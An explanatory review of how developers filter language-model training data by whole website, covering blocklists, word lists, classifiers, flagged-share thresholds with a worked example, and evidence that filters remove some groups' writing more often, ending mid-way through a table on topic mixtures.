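# What source-level content filtering thresholds do to language model knowledge and values

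## How training text is collected, flagged and removed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by running a neural network over an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting the network's internal numbers so that its predictions improve. What the model knows, and some of how it tends to behave, comes from that writing, so developers have reason to filter it. They can remove unwanted pages one at a time, or remove an entire website once too many of its pages look bad. The second practice, called source-level filtering, also removes the site's good pages, and it requires someone to choose the threshold at which a site counts as bad.

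### From web pages to tokens

Most training text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save a copy of each. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes an archive of such copies, and most open collections of training text start from it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added every month.

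Only a small part of a crawl reaches the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI prepared the text for its Beam model. The company started with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. Removing near-copies then cut the general English portion from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, simple rules on features such as page length cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. All of these cuts were for duplication or quality. Reflection also filtered harmful content and personal data, but the report describes that work only in general terms.

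Those figures count tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model predicts. A document is one page, post or article. A source is a place many documents come from, such as a website, a forum or a named collection like Wikipedia.

A source can be defined as a whole registered domain or as a single subdomain. A university, for example, may have one domain for the whole institution and dozens of subdomains for its departments. *Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) crawled outward from 82 starting points and scored the pages with a maths classifier. Inside the starting subdomain, 28.5% of pages passed, compared with 1.33% elsewhere on the same registered domain. A rule that judges a source by its pages could therefore keep or remove the same page depending on whether the developer treats the subdomain or the whole domain as the source. The measurement covers only maths,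 but blogging platforms and large forums, which host many unrelated writers, are probably no more uniform.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the long main run on raw text. Midtraining, also called annealing, is a shorter run on selected text, and post-training teaches the model how to behave, for example how to answer questions and when to decline. Developers apply content filters mainly to pretraining text. They also set a mixture weight for each source or domain, which is the proportion of training tokens drawn from it. Albalak and colleagues distinguish filtering, which determines whether a text is included, from mixing, which determines how many times the model is trained on it. Dropping a source is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

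### Three ways to flag a page

A flag marks a document that a filter has judged unwanted. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts toxicity filters by whether they rely on web addresses, word lists or classifiers.

Address lists take the least computation, because a filter can apply them without processing the page's text. Many open datasets use the UT1 blocklist. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and robots both add to it, schools use it to control internet access, and its adult section has about 3.7 million entries.

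Word lists flag pages by the words they contain. The best-known case is C4, a web corpus from 2020, whose makers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces that list to a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of autocompleted queries. The list includes "sex", a word needed on medical pages. Such lists also ignore context. Arnett and colleagues found one common insult throughout a set of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or another animal.

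Classifiers are small models that learn from labelled examples and give each document a score, often between 0 and 1. The developer then picks a cut-off and flags documents on the wrong side of it. This method handles context better, but a classifier can be very inaccurate on text unlike its training examples. When Arnett and colleagues ran a classifier built for modern web text on old books and periodicals, it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and put too much weight on words such as "fear" and "army".

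Developers often combine the methods. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes an English corpus filtered with a blocklist of about 13 million domains, a list of 36,289 words, and two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography. The developers kept the word list conservative to avoid deleting too much, and relied on the classifiers to catch what it missed.

### Three units of removal

After flagging a page, a developer can remove only the unwanted words (token-level filtering), the whole document (document-level filtering), or everything from that source (source-level filtering). Any unwanted text that remains is residue.

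*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland, describes a pipeline that uses all three units for different purposes. Its developers searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers, leaving the surrounding text alone. They also trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. Because that share is fixed, it stays at 5% however toxic the web text in a language is overall. Where a publisher had refused AI crawlers, they removed the whole website or the parts closed to crawlers.

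One variant of token-level filtering leaves flagged tokens in the text, where the model can use them as context, but does not train the model to produce them. Apertus's developers masked about 2% of all tokens in this way, though they did it to prevent word-for-word memorisation and did not select tokens by their content.

The source-level rule excludes every document from a source when the share of its documents that are flagged exceeds a set threshold.

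That rule contains two thresholds, which are easy to confuse. The first is the score at which a page is flagged. The second, the source-level threshold, is the share of flagged pages at which the developer removes the whole source. If 12% of a forum's posts are flagged, a 10% threshold removes the entire forum, while a 15% threshold keeps all of it, including the flagged posts, unless the developer also filters individual documents. A stricter classifier would raise that 12% even if the forum did not change. To interpret a statement such as "we removed sites with more than 10% toxic pages", a reader therefore also needs to know how the developer decided that a page was toxic.

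### Whole-source exclusion in practice

The most common form of whole-source exclusion uses an address blocklist instead of counting flagged content. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) set the pattern for many later corpora. The dataset's builders banned 4.6 million domains and judged adult material by address alone, because content classifiers and word lists tend to delete legal and medical pages and writing by minorities. Blocking whole sites also causes errors, and a few mistakes about large sites can outweigh thousands of correct decisions about small ones. In a trial on 832 million pages, the list matched 0.73%, and fewer than a hundred large domains listed by mistake accounted for a significant part of those matches.

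Hugging Face began its pipeline with the same kind of step in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and repeated it for other languages in *FineWeb2* (2025). The practice continues in *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline that rejects any page whose registered domain appears in any UT1 category, before analyzing the content. That step removed 0.26%. In *Olmo 3* (2025), address filters removed 0.9% of the pool, while all the simple rules together removed 76%. Some of that 0.9% was removed page by page, because the filters also match banned words in the address of a single page.

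Model reports are vaguer about thresholds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta removed domains that held large amounts of personal information, domains ranked as harmful under its safety standards, and known adult sites. "Large amounts" suggests a threshold per site, but the report gives no number. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes removing every page from a list of news outlets, publishers and e-book sites for copyright reasons.

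Publisher opt-outs remove far more text than the adult blocklists. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a study of what models lose when developers respect such opt-outs, lists the crawlers whose exclusion counts as an opt-out, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Apertus's developers fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text. They then deleted everything those files closed to AI crawlers, including text collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of multilingual ones. They kept sites where they found no robots.txt file, whereas *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes a French-English model, reports dropping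 such sites.

Excluding a source can still leave some of its text in a corpus. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* reports passages from the New York Times in a corpus that honoured the newspaper's opt-out, because another site had quoted them. An opt-out is a poor stand-in for a content threshold, though, because it has nothing to do with whether a page is toxic or dangerous.

### Published cut-offs

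Very few pipelines state what share of a source's pages must be flagged before they act on the whole source. The one clear case of exclusion is described in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, by Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024). They first dropped any page in which listed expressions made up more than 5% of the characters. Unsuitable material remained, so they also blocked whole hosts. They blocked a host if more than 0.1% of its pages contained the name of a dating site, or if more than 0.5% contained any listed expression, which meant six such pages were enough to block a thousand-page site. They also blocked every site on the UT1 blocklist, the message board 5ch, and Wikipedia, which they planned to add back from a cleaner copy. Together these steps cut the corpus from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million.

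Okazaki and colleagues set those percentages by hand. They preferred to catch too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that the list therefore includes many harmless websites. Their experiments compared models trained on the finished corpus with models trained on other Japanese corpora, so the results don't separate the effect of the host rule from the effects of everything else they did.

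Developers more often use the same arithmetic in reverse, to find good sources. The pipeline in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) classed a domain as mathematical when an earlier pass had collected more than 10% of its pages. Garg and colleagues sampled up to 500 pages from each candidate subdomain and admitted the subdomain if at least 10% of them scored 3 or higher on a maths classifier; 1,146 of 4,824 passed. The 10% thresholds for admitting a maths site are much higher than the 0.5% of bad pages at which Okazaki and colleagues removed a site. Neither figure came from training several models at different cut-offs and picking the best.

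### Knowledge, calibration and values

A filter can change a model in several ways that need separate names. Knowledge means facts and skills that a model can use, and researchers usually measure it by asking questions and scoring the answers. A wrong answer or a refusal does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model has but does not show in ordinary answers. Researchers look for it by other means, such as retraining the model too briefly to teach it the subject from scratch.

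Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it answers with 80% confidence. A model that loses knowledge of a subject may or may not become less confident in its answers about it.

A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, and "values" here means propensities that favour some outcomes over others across many situations. The term does not imply that a model has convictions as a person does. Values are distinct from knowledge because a model can describe a fraud accurately and have no tendency to commit one. Removing text about fraud might therefore change how well the model describes fraud, its tendency to commit it, both or neither.

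### Why direct evidence is thin

Hardly anyone has trained models that differ only in the source-level threshold. One reason is that developers rarely judge text by its source. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) observes that the usual quality signals are based only on a page's text, not on features of its host. Blocklists do filter by source, but a site is either listed or not, so there is no flagged-share threshold to vary.

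Albalak and colleagues note that few organisations can afford large experiments on data selection and that many of those keep the results to themselves. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and found that most developers no longer release their filtering scripts or results. They found no strategy for filtering harmful text in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The effect of a blocklist may also be too small to see in ordinary tests. Reflection AI treated any change in training efficiency of 5% or less as noise. A blocklist that affects under 1% of pages would probably fall inside that margin on general benchmarks, even if it changed how much the model knew about one subject.

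*Beyond the pale* (2026) found that domain statistics had limited value for screening out extremist text. It examined 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open training corpus, and the extremist ones were spread across many domains, mostly one document each. The forum KiwiFarms, with five documents in the sample, was an exception. The small sample limits this evidence. Dolma is so large that even an entirely extremist site would often appear in the sample only once, and estimating a site's flagged share takes many pages from that site.

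The closest experiments test the two parts of the rule separately. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested score cut-offs for individual documents in some runs and the removal of whole domains in others. Those domains were broad categories, such as code, legal text and online forums, removed by type regardless of how many of their pages were flagged.

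## What a source-level threshold removes and what it leaves

Under a source-level rule, whether a page stays in the training data depends on the other pages on its site. Simple arithmetic gives the amounts of unwanted and harmless text the rule removes, which depend on the classifier's error rates and on how unwanted text is distributed across sites.

### From flagged share to true share

Suppose a source s has n documents, and a share p of them is really unwanted. The rest are benign. A classifier flags a share a of the unwanted documents (its true-positive rate) and, by mistake, a share b of the benign ones (its false-positive rate). The expected flagged share is then

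q = ap + b(1 − p)

and the developer drops the source if the measured q exceeds the source-level threshold, written τ (tau).

On a site with no unwanted pages, p is zero and q, the share of pages flagged, equals b, the classifier's false positive rate. On a site where every page is unwanted, q equals a, the share of unwanted pages the classifier catches. A threshold below b therefore removes clean sites along with bad ones. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of benign pages, a 4% threshold would delete the whole corpus except for a few sites that happened to get fewer false flags than expected.

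Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

The estimate works as long as a, the share of unwanted pages the classifier catches, is larger than b, the share of benign pages it wrongly flags. If a is 80%, b is 5%, and the classifier flags 10% of a site's pages, the estimated true share of unwanted pages is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. To drop sites that are more than 10% unwanted, a developer using this classifier would need to set the threshold τ at 12.5%. The estimate is very sensitive to b. For the same site, it would be 10.3% if b were 2%, and 1.4% if b were 9%.

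False flags matter this much because unwanted pages are rare. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) labelled 3 million sampled pages and classed as toxic 4.1% of those from Common Crawl, 3.9% from FineWeb and 2.11% from C4. On a site with Common Crawl's average rate of toxic pages, the classifier above would flag about 8% of pages, and roughly six in ten of those flags would be wrong.

If a and b were the same for every site, the correction would hardly be needed, because it would leave the ranking of sites unchanged and so amount to picking a different τ. But when b varies from site to site, a harmless site with a high b can rank above a bad one.

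There is good evidence that b varies. For example, capital letters skewed the scores of the classifier that Arnett and colleagues ran on old newspapers. Language is another likely cause. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* ran a popular English-trained quality classifier over many hosts and reports a median score of 0.29 for non-English hosts and 0.0005 for English ones. That classifier rates usefulness for training, not toxicity, but a toxicity classifier trained mainly on English could go wrong in the same way.

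Page length also affects what a word list removes. According to the corpus sizes in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, C4's word list removed under 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The average deleted page was about 1,400 tokens long, compared with about 430 for the average page kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a site that publishes long articles will tend to have a higher flagged share than a site with short pages on the same subjects.

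### A worked example

Each choice of τ has three results worth tracking:

- Recall is the number of unwanted documents in dropped sources, divided by the number in all sources: Σpn over the sources with q > τ, divided by Σpn over every source.
- Benign text lost is the number of benign documents in dropped sources: Σ(1 − p)n over the sources with q > τ.
- Residue is the number of unwanted documents in the sources that stay: Σpn over the sources with q ≤ τ.

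Lowering τ can only raise recall and benign loss and lower the residue count. In an invented corpus of a million documents from four sources, these numbers change unevenly. One source is a support site, perhaps for people who have suffered abuse. Its pages describe abuse, so the classifier wrongly flags many of them. The classifier makes no errors on the other three sources.

| Source | Documents | Unwanted | Flagged | Flagged share |
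|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hate forum | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| B, general forum | 300,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4% |
| C, support site | 20,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 15% |
| D, news and reference | 670,000 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 0.3% |

Three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Sources dropped | Unwanted removed | Benign lost | Unwanted share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 6,000 (30%) | 4,000 | 1.43% |
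| 10% | A, C | 6,100 (30%) | 23,900 | 1.44% |
| 3% | A, B, C | 18,100 (90%) | 311,900 | 0.30% |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% removes 100 more unwanted pages and 19,900 more benign ones from this corpus, all from the support site. That site was cleaner than average, so the proportion of unwanted pages in the remaining corpus rises very slightly. Lowering the threshold to 3% removes most of the unwanted text, but also almost a third of the benign text.

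The results also change in jumps, and no threshold in this corpus gives a recall between 30% and 90%. Lowering τ from 14% to 5% changes nothing, but lowering it from 4.1% to 3.9% removes 300,000 documents. The curve is smoother in a real corpus, which has millions of sources, but a very large site still causes a jump. No threshold can remove the 2,010 unwanted pages in D without dropping the entire corpus.

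Document-level filtering with the same flags would do far better here, removing all 20,110 unwanted pages and losing only 2,900 benign ones, all from C. Token-level filtering would also keep the harmless parts of flagged pages. There is therefore little reason to filter whole sources unless the classifier misses unwanted pages.

Suppose the filter misses 30% of unwanted pages everywhere. Forum A's flagged share falls to 42%, so a 20% threshold still removes the whole forum, including 1,800 unwanted pages that the filter didn't flag. Document-level filtering would leave those pages in place. This is an advantage of source-level filtering, because the pages a filter misses are not necessarily milder than the ones it catches. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* notes that text can be hateful without containing any word on a blocklist.

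The same weakness has the opposite effect on B. Its flagged share drops from 4% to 2.8%, just under the 3% threshold, so the filter now keeps the whole forum, including the 8,400 pages the classifier flagged. Recall at τ = 3% falls from 90% to 30%, although the threshold and corpus are unchanged. A developer who switches classifiers therefore has to choose τ again.

Document-level filtering worsens less with the weaker classifier. It catches 70% of the unwanted pages and still loses 2,900 benign ones. A developer can also combine the two methods, dropping all of A at a 20% threshold and removing flagged pages from everything else. That removes 79% of the unwanted text and 6,900 benign pages. Compared with document-level filtering alone, the combination removes another 1,800 unwanted forum posts that the classifier missed, along with 4,000 more benign ones. Whether that is worth it depends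 on how harmful those 1,800 posts are to a model.

### Small sites and borderline sites

The example assumed that the developer measures each flagged share exactly, which is badly wrong for small sites. If a site has 20 pages and an expected flagged share of 5%, a developer using a 10% threshold drops it when three or more pages are flagged. If the flags fall independently, the chances of zero, one and two flags are 35.8%, 37.7% and 18.9%, so the chance of dropping the site is about 7.5%. Among 100,000 such sites, the rule would drop about 7,500. For a 200-page site with the same expected share, the chance is only about 0.1%.

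Even the wording of the rule matters at this sample size. If the developer drops sites at "10% or more" instead of "more than 10%", two flags are enough to drop a site, and the chance of a wrongful drop rises from 7.5% to 26%.

Very low thresholds can remove a small site because of a single page. The criteria that Okazaki and colleagues published for blocking hosts include no minimum page count. Under their 0.5% limit for listed expressions, one matching page was enough to remove any host with fewer than 200 pages. Under the 0.1% limit for names of dating sites, one page was enough to remove any host with fewer than 1,000. These criteria would have removed a small personal blog that mentioned a dating site once, but could have kept a large portal that mentioned it hundreds of times.

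The same thing happens inside documents. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first language model for phones, describes a filter that removes a page when its ratio of profane terms exceeds 0.005. The developers chose a ratio to avoid losing pages with an isolated swear word. But if the ratio counts words, the filter still removes any page shorter than 200 words that contains one.

The number of pages a developer sees per site depends on the crawl. In the main sample of *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, 3 million documents came from about 530,000 hosts, on average fewer than six per host, even after excluding hosts with only one or two documents. That sample covered about 0.25% of one crawl's files, so a developer using the full crawl would have more pages per site. But if a developer has only five pages from a site, the flagged share can only be 0%, 20%, 40%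 and so on, so any threshold under 20% removes the site if one page is flagged.

The same study measured how well a few pages predict the rest of a host, based on the share of pages above a quality cut-off. The rank correlation between the sample and the remaining pages was 0.53 with three pages and 0.57 with five, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. That was good enough to decide which hosts to crawl further, which was the study's purpose, but a developer who deletes sites needs more certainty. Toxic pages are also much rarer than good ones on most sites, so a small sample will usually contain none and make bad sites look clean.

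Large sites have a similar problem if the developer scores only a sample of their pages. Forum B in the example has a true flagged share of 4%. A random sample of 500 pages would put it at or below 3% about 15% of the time, so whether 300,000 documents stay or go would depend on which pages the developer drew.

Developers can reduce the noise with two standard methods. They can filter documents one by one on sites below a minimum number of pages, instead of scoring the whole site. Or they can pull small samples towards the average, for instance by adding 100 imaginary pages with 4 flags to every site. A 20-page site with 3 flags then scores 7/120, or 5.8%, and is kept, while one with 12 flags scores 13.3% and is removed. Neither method fixes cliffs, which come from treating a site as a single unit however large it is.

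### Sites with many unrelated authors

The flagged share of a large platform is an average over people who may have no connection to one another. Suppose all 12,000 unwanted posts in forum B come from a single board with 15,000 posts, giving that board a flagged share of 80%. If the developer treats each board as a separate source and keeps τ at 20%, the rule removes hate forum A and that board. With exact flags, recall is just under 90%, about the same as at the 3% threshold, but the benign loss is 7,000 pages instead of 311,900.

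So in some corpora, the choice of what counts as a source matters much more than the choice of τ. But splitting a source into smaller ones helps only if the bad pages cluster. If every board of the forum had the same 4% of unwanted posts, splitting it up would achieve nothing, and the developer would be estimating flagged shares from smaller samples.

Blocklists have this problem with user-written sites. The UT1 list has separate entries for domains and individual addresses, and according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, it covers several social networks because some of their users post adult material. Large domains listed by mistake, including blogging platforms, distorted the trial in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. A blogging platform is close to the worst case for a whole-site rule because it has a huge number of pages with almost no editorial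 connection between them.

### How unevenly unwanted text is spread

The usefulness of a source-level rule therefore depends on where the unwanted text is. If most of it is on sites like A, a high threshold removes it with little loss of other text, but if most is on sites like B and D, no threshold works well. Settling the question would require data on how the flagged share of toxic or dangerous text is distributed across websites. None of the studies described here provides this, so the available evidence is indirect.

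The best measurement is of quality and comes from *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, which scored its pages with ten classifiers, six for quality and four for topics such as medicine. It calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between hosts and how much lay among pages of the same host. The between-host share would be 1 if every page of a host had the same score, and 0 if the host carried no information about the score. The measured share was between 0.43 and 0.62, so knowing a page's host accounts for about half of the variation in its score.

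Source-level filtering would partly work on toxicity if toxicity clustered by site the way quality does, but it may not. Quality probably depends a lot on who runs a site, while a user can post something hateful on any site with a comment box, so quality plausibly clusters more than toxicity does. But pornography has whole sites to itself. In the Common Crawl sample of *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sexual content alone made up 2.2% of pages, more than half of all toxic content, compared with 0.82% for illegal activities and 0.24% for content labeled ideological harm. A threshold that works for sexual content could easily fail for ideological harm.

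Two other results point towards wide dispersal. *Beyond the pale* found scattered extremist documents in its small sample. FineWeb, whose pipeline starts by blocking listed adult sites, still had almost the same share of toxic pages as raw Common Crawl. This comparison is rough, because the pipeline's other filters also changed which pages were left to count, but it suggests that much toxic text sits on sites that nobody has listed.

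Topics differ more sharply. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to label pages by subject, quality and toxicity, and applied them to more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Adult pages and pages from online communities had the highest rates of toxic content. Pages on what they call sensitive subjects also scored as highly toxic, but this category had the third-highest proportion of high-quality text, and most of it was news reporting on subjects such as war and protests. The study does not show how flagged text divides among sites, because it groups pages by subject and one website can cover many subjects. Still, its results indicate that a flagged-share rule would probably misjudge a news agency that covers wars, which would have a high q for the same reason as the support site in the example.

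How much sources appear to differ also depends on the score at which the developer flags a passage. Arnett and colleagues had a language model rate about two million passages from 13 collections of old books and newspapers from 0 to 3 for violence and four kinds of discrimination. The collections looked alike at the top score, which between 0% and 3% of passages in each received. They differed more when any score above 0 counted, and the American newspapers and books were among the worst, mostly because the model scored almost any description of a violent event above 0. A 5% threshold would probably keep every collection if only the top score counted as a flag, but it could remove whole archives for reporting on crime and war if any score above 0 did.

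### Whose text gets flagged by mistake

The false-positive rate also differs between groups of people. There is more evidence about these differences than about differences between websites, but all of it concerns filters that judge pages or sentences.

The oldest large audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what C4's word list had deleted. The auditors rebuilt the corpus without the word list, compared the two versions, and grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The design was careful, but the figures are dated because C4 comes from 2019 crawls and few developers would now delete every page with a listed word.

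They then checked 22 kinds of identity terms and found that pages mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to have been removed. They read 50 of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the pages they read were offensive or sexual, so the list was partly working as intended.

The audit's best-known result is that the word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. A statistical model trained on tweets had assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled.

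Later work suggests some caution about the 42%. *Data Caricatures* (2025) used the same dialect model on C4 and had annotators check its output. They found features of African American English in 45% of the documents to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in 23% of those above 0.9, where the model should have been most reliable. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. Some of what the 2021 audit counted as dialect was therefore probably web spam, which a filter might reasonably delete.

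The direction of the effect seems to hold up, though. *Data Caricatures* also tested 16 more recent filters, which sort text by language, toxicity or quality, on large matched samples of African American and White-aligned English from the web. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the African American texts. The weakness in the dialect model affects this comparison too, but evidence from grammar suggests a similar effect. Every African American grammatical feature the study checked was rarer after filtering with C4's word list.

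Stranisci and Hardmeier measured whose names current filters remove. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl, then used software to find mentions of people and link them to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions, two-thirds of them of Western men. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions lost. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

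| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
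| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five toxicity filters removed mentions of a group of women at a higher rate than mentions of any other group. The fastText and profanity-check classifiers removed mentions of Western women three to four times as often as mentions of Western men, though losses were under 1% for every classifier. The quality filters removed far more text, including a larger share of mentions of men than of women. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept over 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged.

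Part of the gap between women and men comes from intended removals, since a filter aimed at pornography will remove mentions of pornographic actors. That was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, though it isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The study did not measure how many of the removed sentences were harmful, so its percentages include both correct and mistaken removals.

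The matched words suggest that many of the matches were wrong. The five most frequent hits for the C4 list included "dick", which must often be a first name in sentences about named people, and the top hits for the Hatebase list included "married to". The classifiers' results also differed, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. The developer's choice of off-the-shelf classifier can therefore greatly affect a site's flagged share and whether the site is kept at a given τ.

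Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did ask people in a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran four filters over sentences from a similar crawl and had two linguistics students read 500 of them. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, and they agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. The 88.5% figure can't be applied to all flags, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and the students were weighing the harm of deletion against the harm of keeping the text. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a low false-positive rate.

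In the follow-up, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. These percentages are high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They show which filter was responsible for a group's flags, but give little indication of how often an ordinary sentence about that group gets flagged. Unlike the C4 list, the Hatebase list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often than those mentioning cisgender people.

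### How a site threshold could enlarge these errors

No experiment has applied a flagged-share threshold and then measured whose writing it removed, so the following is an inference from the formula and the page-level evidence.

Suppose two websites have 10,000 pages each, one written in African American English and the other in White-aligned English, and a word list flags 42% of pages on the first and 6.2% on the second, the rates found in the C4 audit. Document-level filtering removes 4,200 pages from the first site and 620 from the second, so more than half of the first site remains. A source-level rule with τ at 20% removes all of the first site and none of the second, because only the first site's rate exceeds the threshold.

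This happens only if τ falls between the two rates. A threshold of 50% would keep both sites, and one of 5% would remove both. The group's writing must also be concentrated on its own sites, such as a community forum, a support site or a local newspaper. These sites are often small, so sampling noise adds to the risk. If the group writes mainly on large general platforms, a source-level rule could protect its writing. A platform with an overall flagged share of 4% stays whole under a 10% threshold, including the wrongly flagged pages that document-level filtering would delete.

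It is unknown which of these effects is larger, since that depends on where people write. *Data Caricatures* suggests that the choice of sources may have more influence than the filters on how much African American English reaches a model. Most of the filters it tested favoured transcripts of natural speech over song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online. If the paper is right, removing a few of the sites that carry natural writing in the dialect would matter more than their page count suggests.

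A developer can check for this kind of error before deleting anything by having people read a sample of flagged pages from each site just above the threshold. On support site C, about three in 100 flagged pages would turn out to be actually unwanted. The site's false-positive rate is 2,900 out of 19,900, or 14.6%. Using that rate in the correction instead of a corpus-wide b lowers the estimated share of unwanted pages from 15% to 0.5%, far below any threshold in the example.

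## Effects on general ability

In the worked example, a 3% threshold removed almost a third of the benign text along with most of the unwanted text. Removing that much text could make a model worse at subjects unrelated to the flagged material, depending largely on what text replaces it in training.

### Exclusion as a mixture weight of zero

Let wᵢ be the mixture weight of source i. Dropping source k sets its weight to zero, and the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again:

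wᵢ′ = wᵢ / (1 − wₖ)

Suppose a forum supplies 2% of a training run of 100 billion tokens. If the developer drops the forum and keeps the run at the same length, the model loses 2 billion forum tokens and gets about 2% more from every other source. The effect on its ability is the difference between what it would have learned from the forum tokens and what it learns from their replacements. For a small source of ordinary text, that difference should be close to zero. In the worked example it could be large, because the 3% threshold raises the share of training text from source D, news and reference, from 67% to 100% if all documents are equally long.

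The tokens that replace filtered text can be new or repeated. If source i holds Uᵢ distinct tokens and supplies a share wᵢ′ of the T training tokens after filtering, training makes an average of Twᵢ′/Uᵢ passes, or epochs, through that source. A developer with unused text can add it, but one who already uses everything must repeat text or train for less time. Studies of filtering disagree mostly because only some of them had unused text available.

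### Estimating what a kind of text is worth

Training one model with a source and one without it measures the source's value directly, but doing this for thousands of sources is too expensive. Domain-mixing methods instead train many small models on random data mixtures and estimate each component's value from the results. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied one such method, RegMix, to a web corpus of 200 billion tokens.

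They did not use websites as ingredients, because there were too many. A corpus of that size contained about 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. They had a large language model sort sample pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles, and trained small classifiers on those labels to sort the rest. For the topics, the method then works as follows:

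1. Draw 512 random mixtures of the 24 topics, scattered around the corpus's natural proportions.
2. Train a small model on 1 billion tokens of each mixture. These models had 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
3. Choose a target test and measure how much probability each small model gives to the correct answers.
4. Fit a regression model, in this case a set of decision trees, that predicts this result from the 24 weights.
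5. Search millions of possible mixtures for the one with the best predicted result. The search capped each topic at 6.5 times its natural share so that no page would have to repeat, and it penalised mixtures far from the natural proportions.
6. Train a larger model on the winning mixture and compare it with a model trained on a random sample.

Wettig and colleagues checked the regression by fitting it without 50 of the mixtures and then using it to rank those 50. The predicted ranking correlated with the true ranking at about 0.9.

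They ran the search for two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, often about an everyday activity. The best mixtures had little in common:

| Topic | Share of corpus | Best mixture for MMLU | Best mixture for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
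| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| History | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

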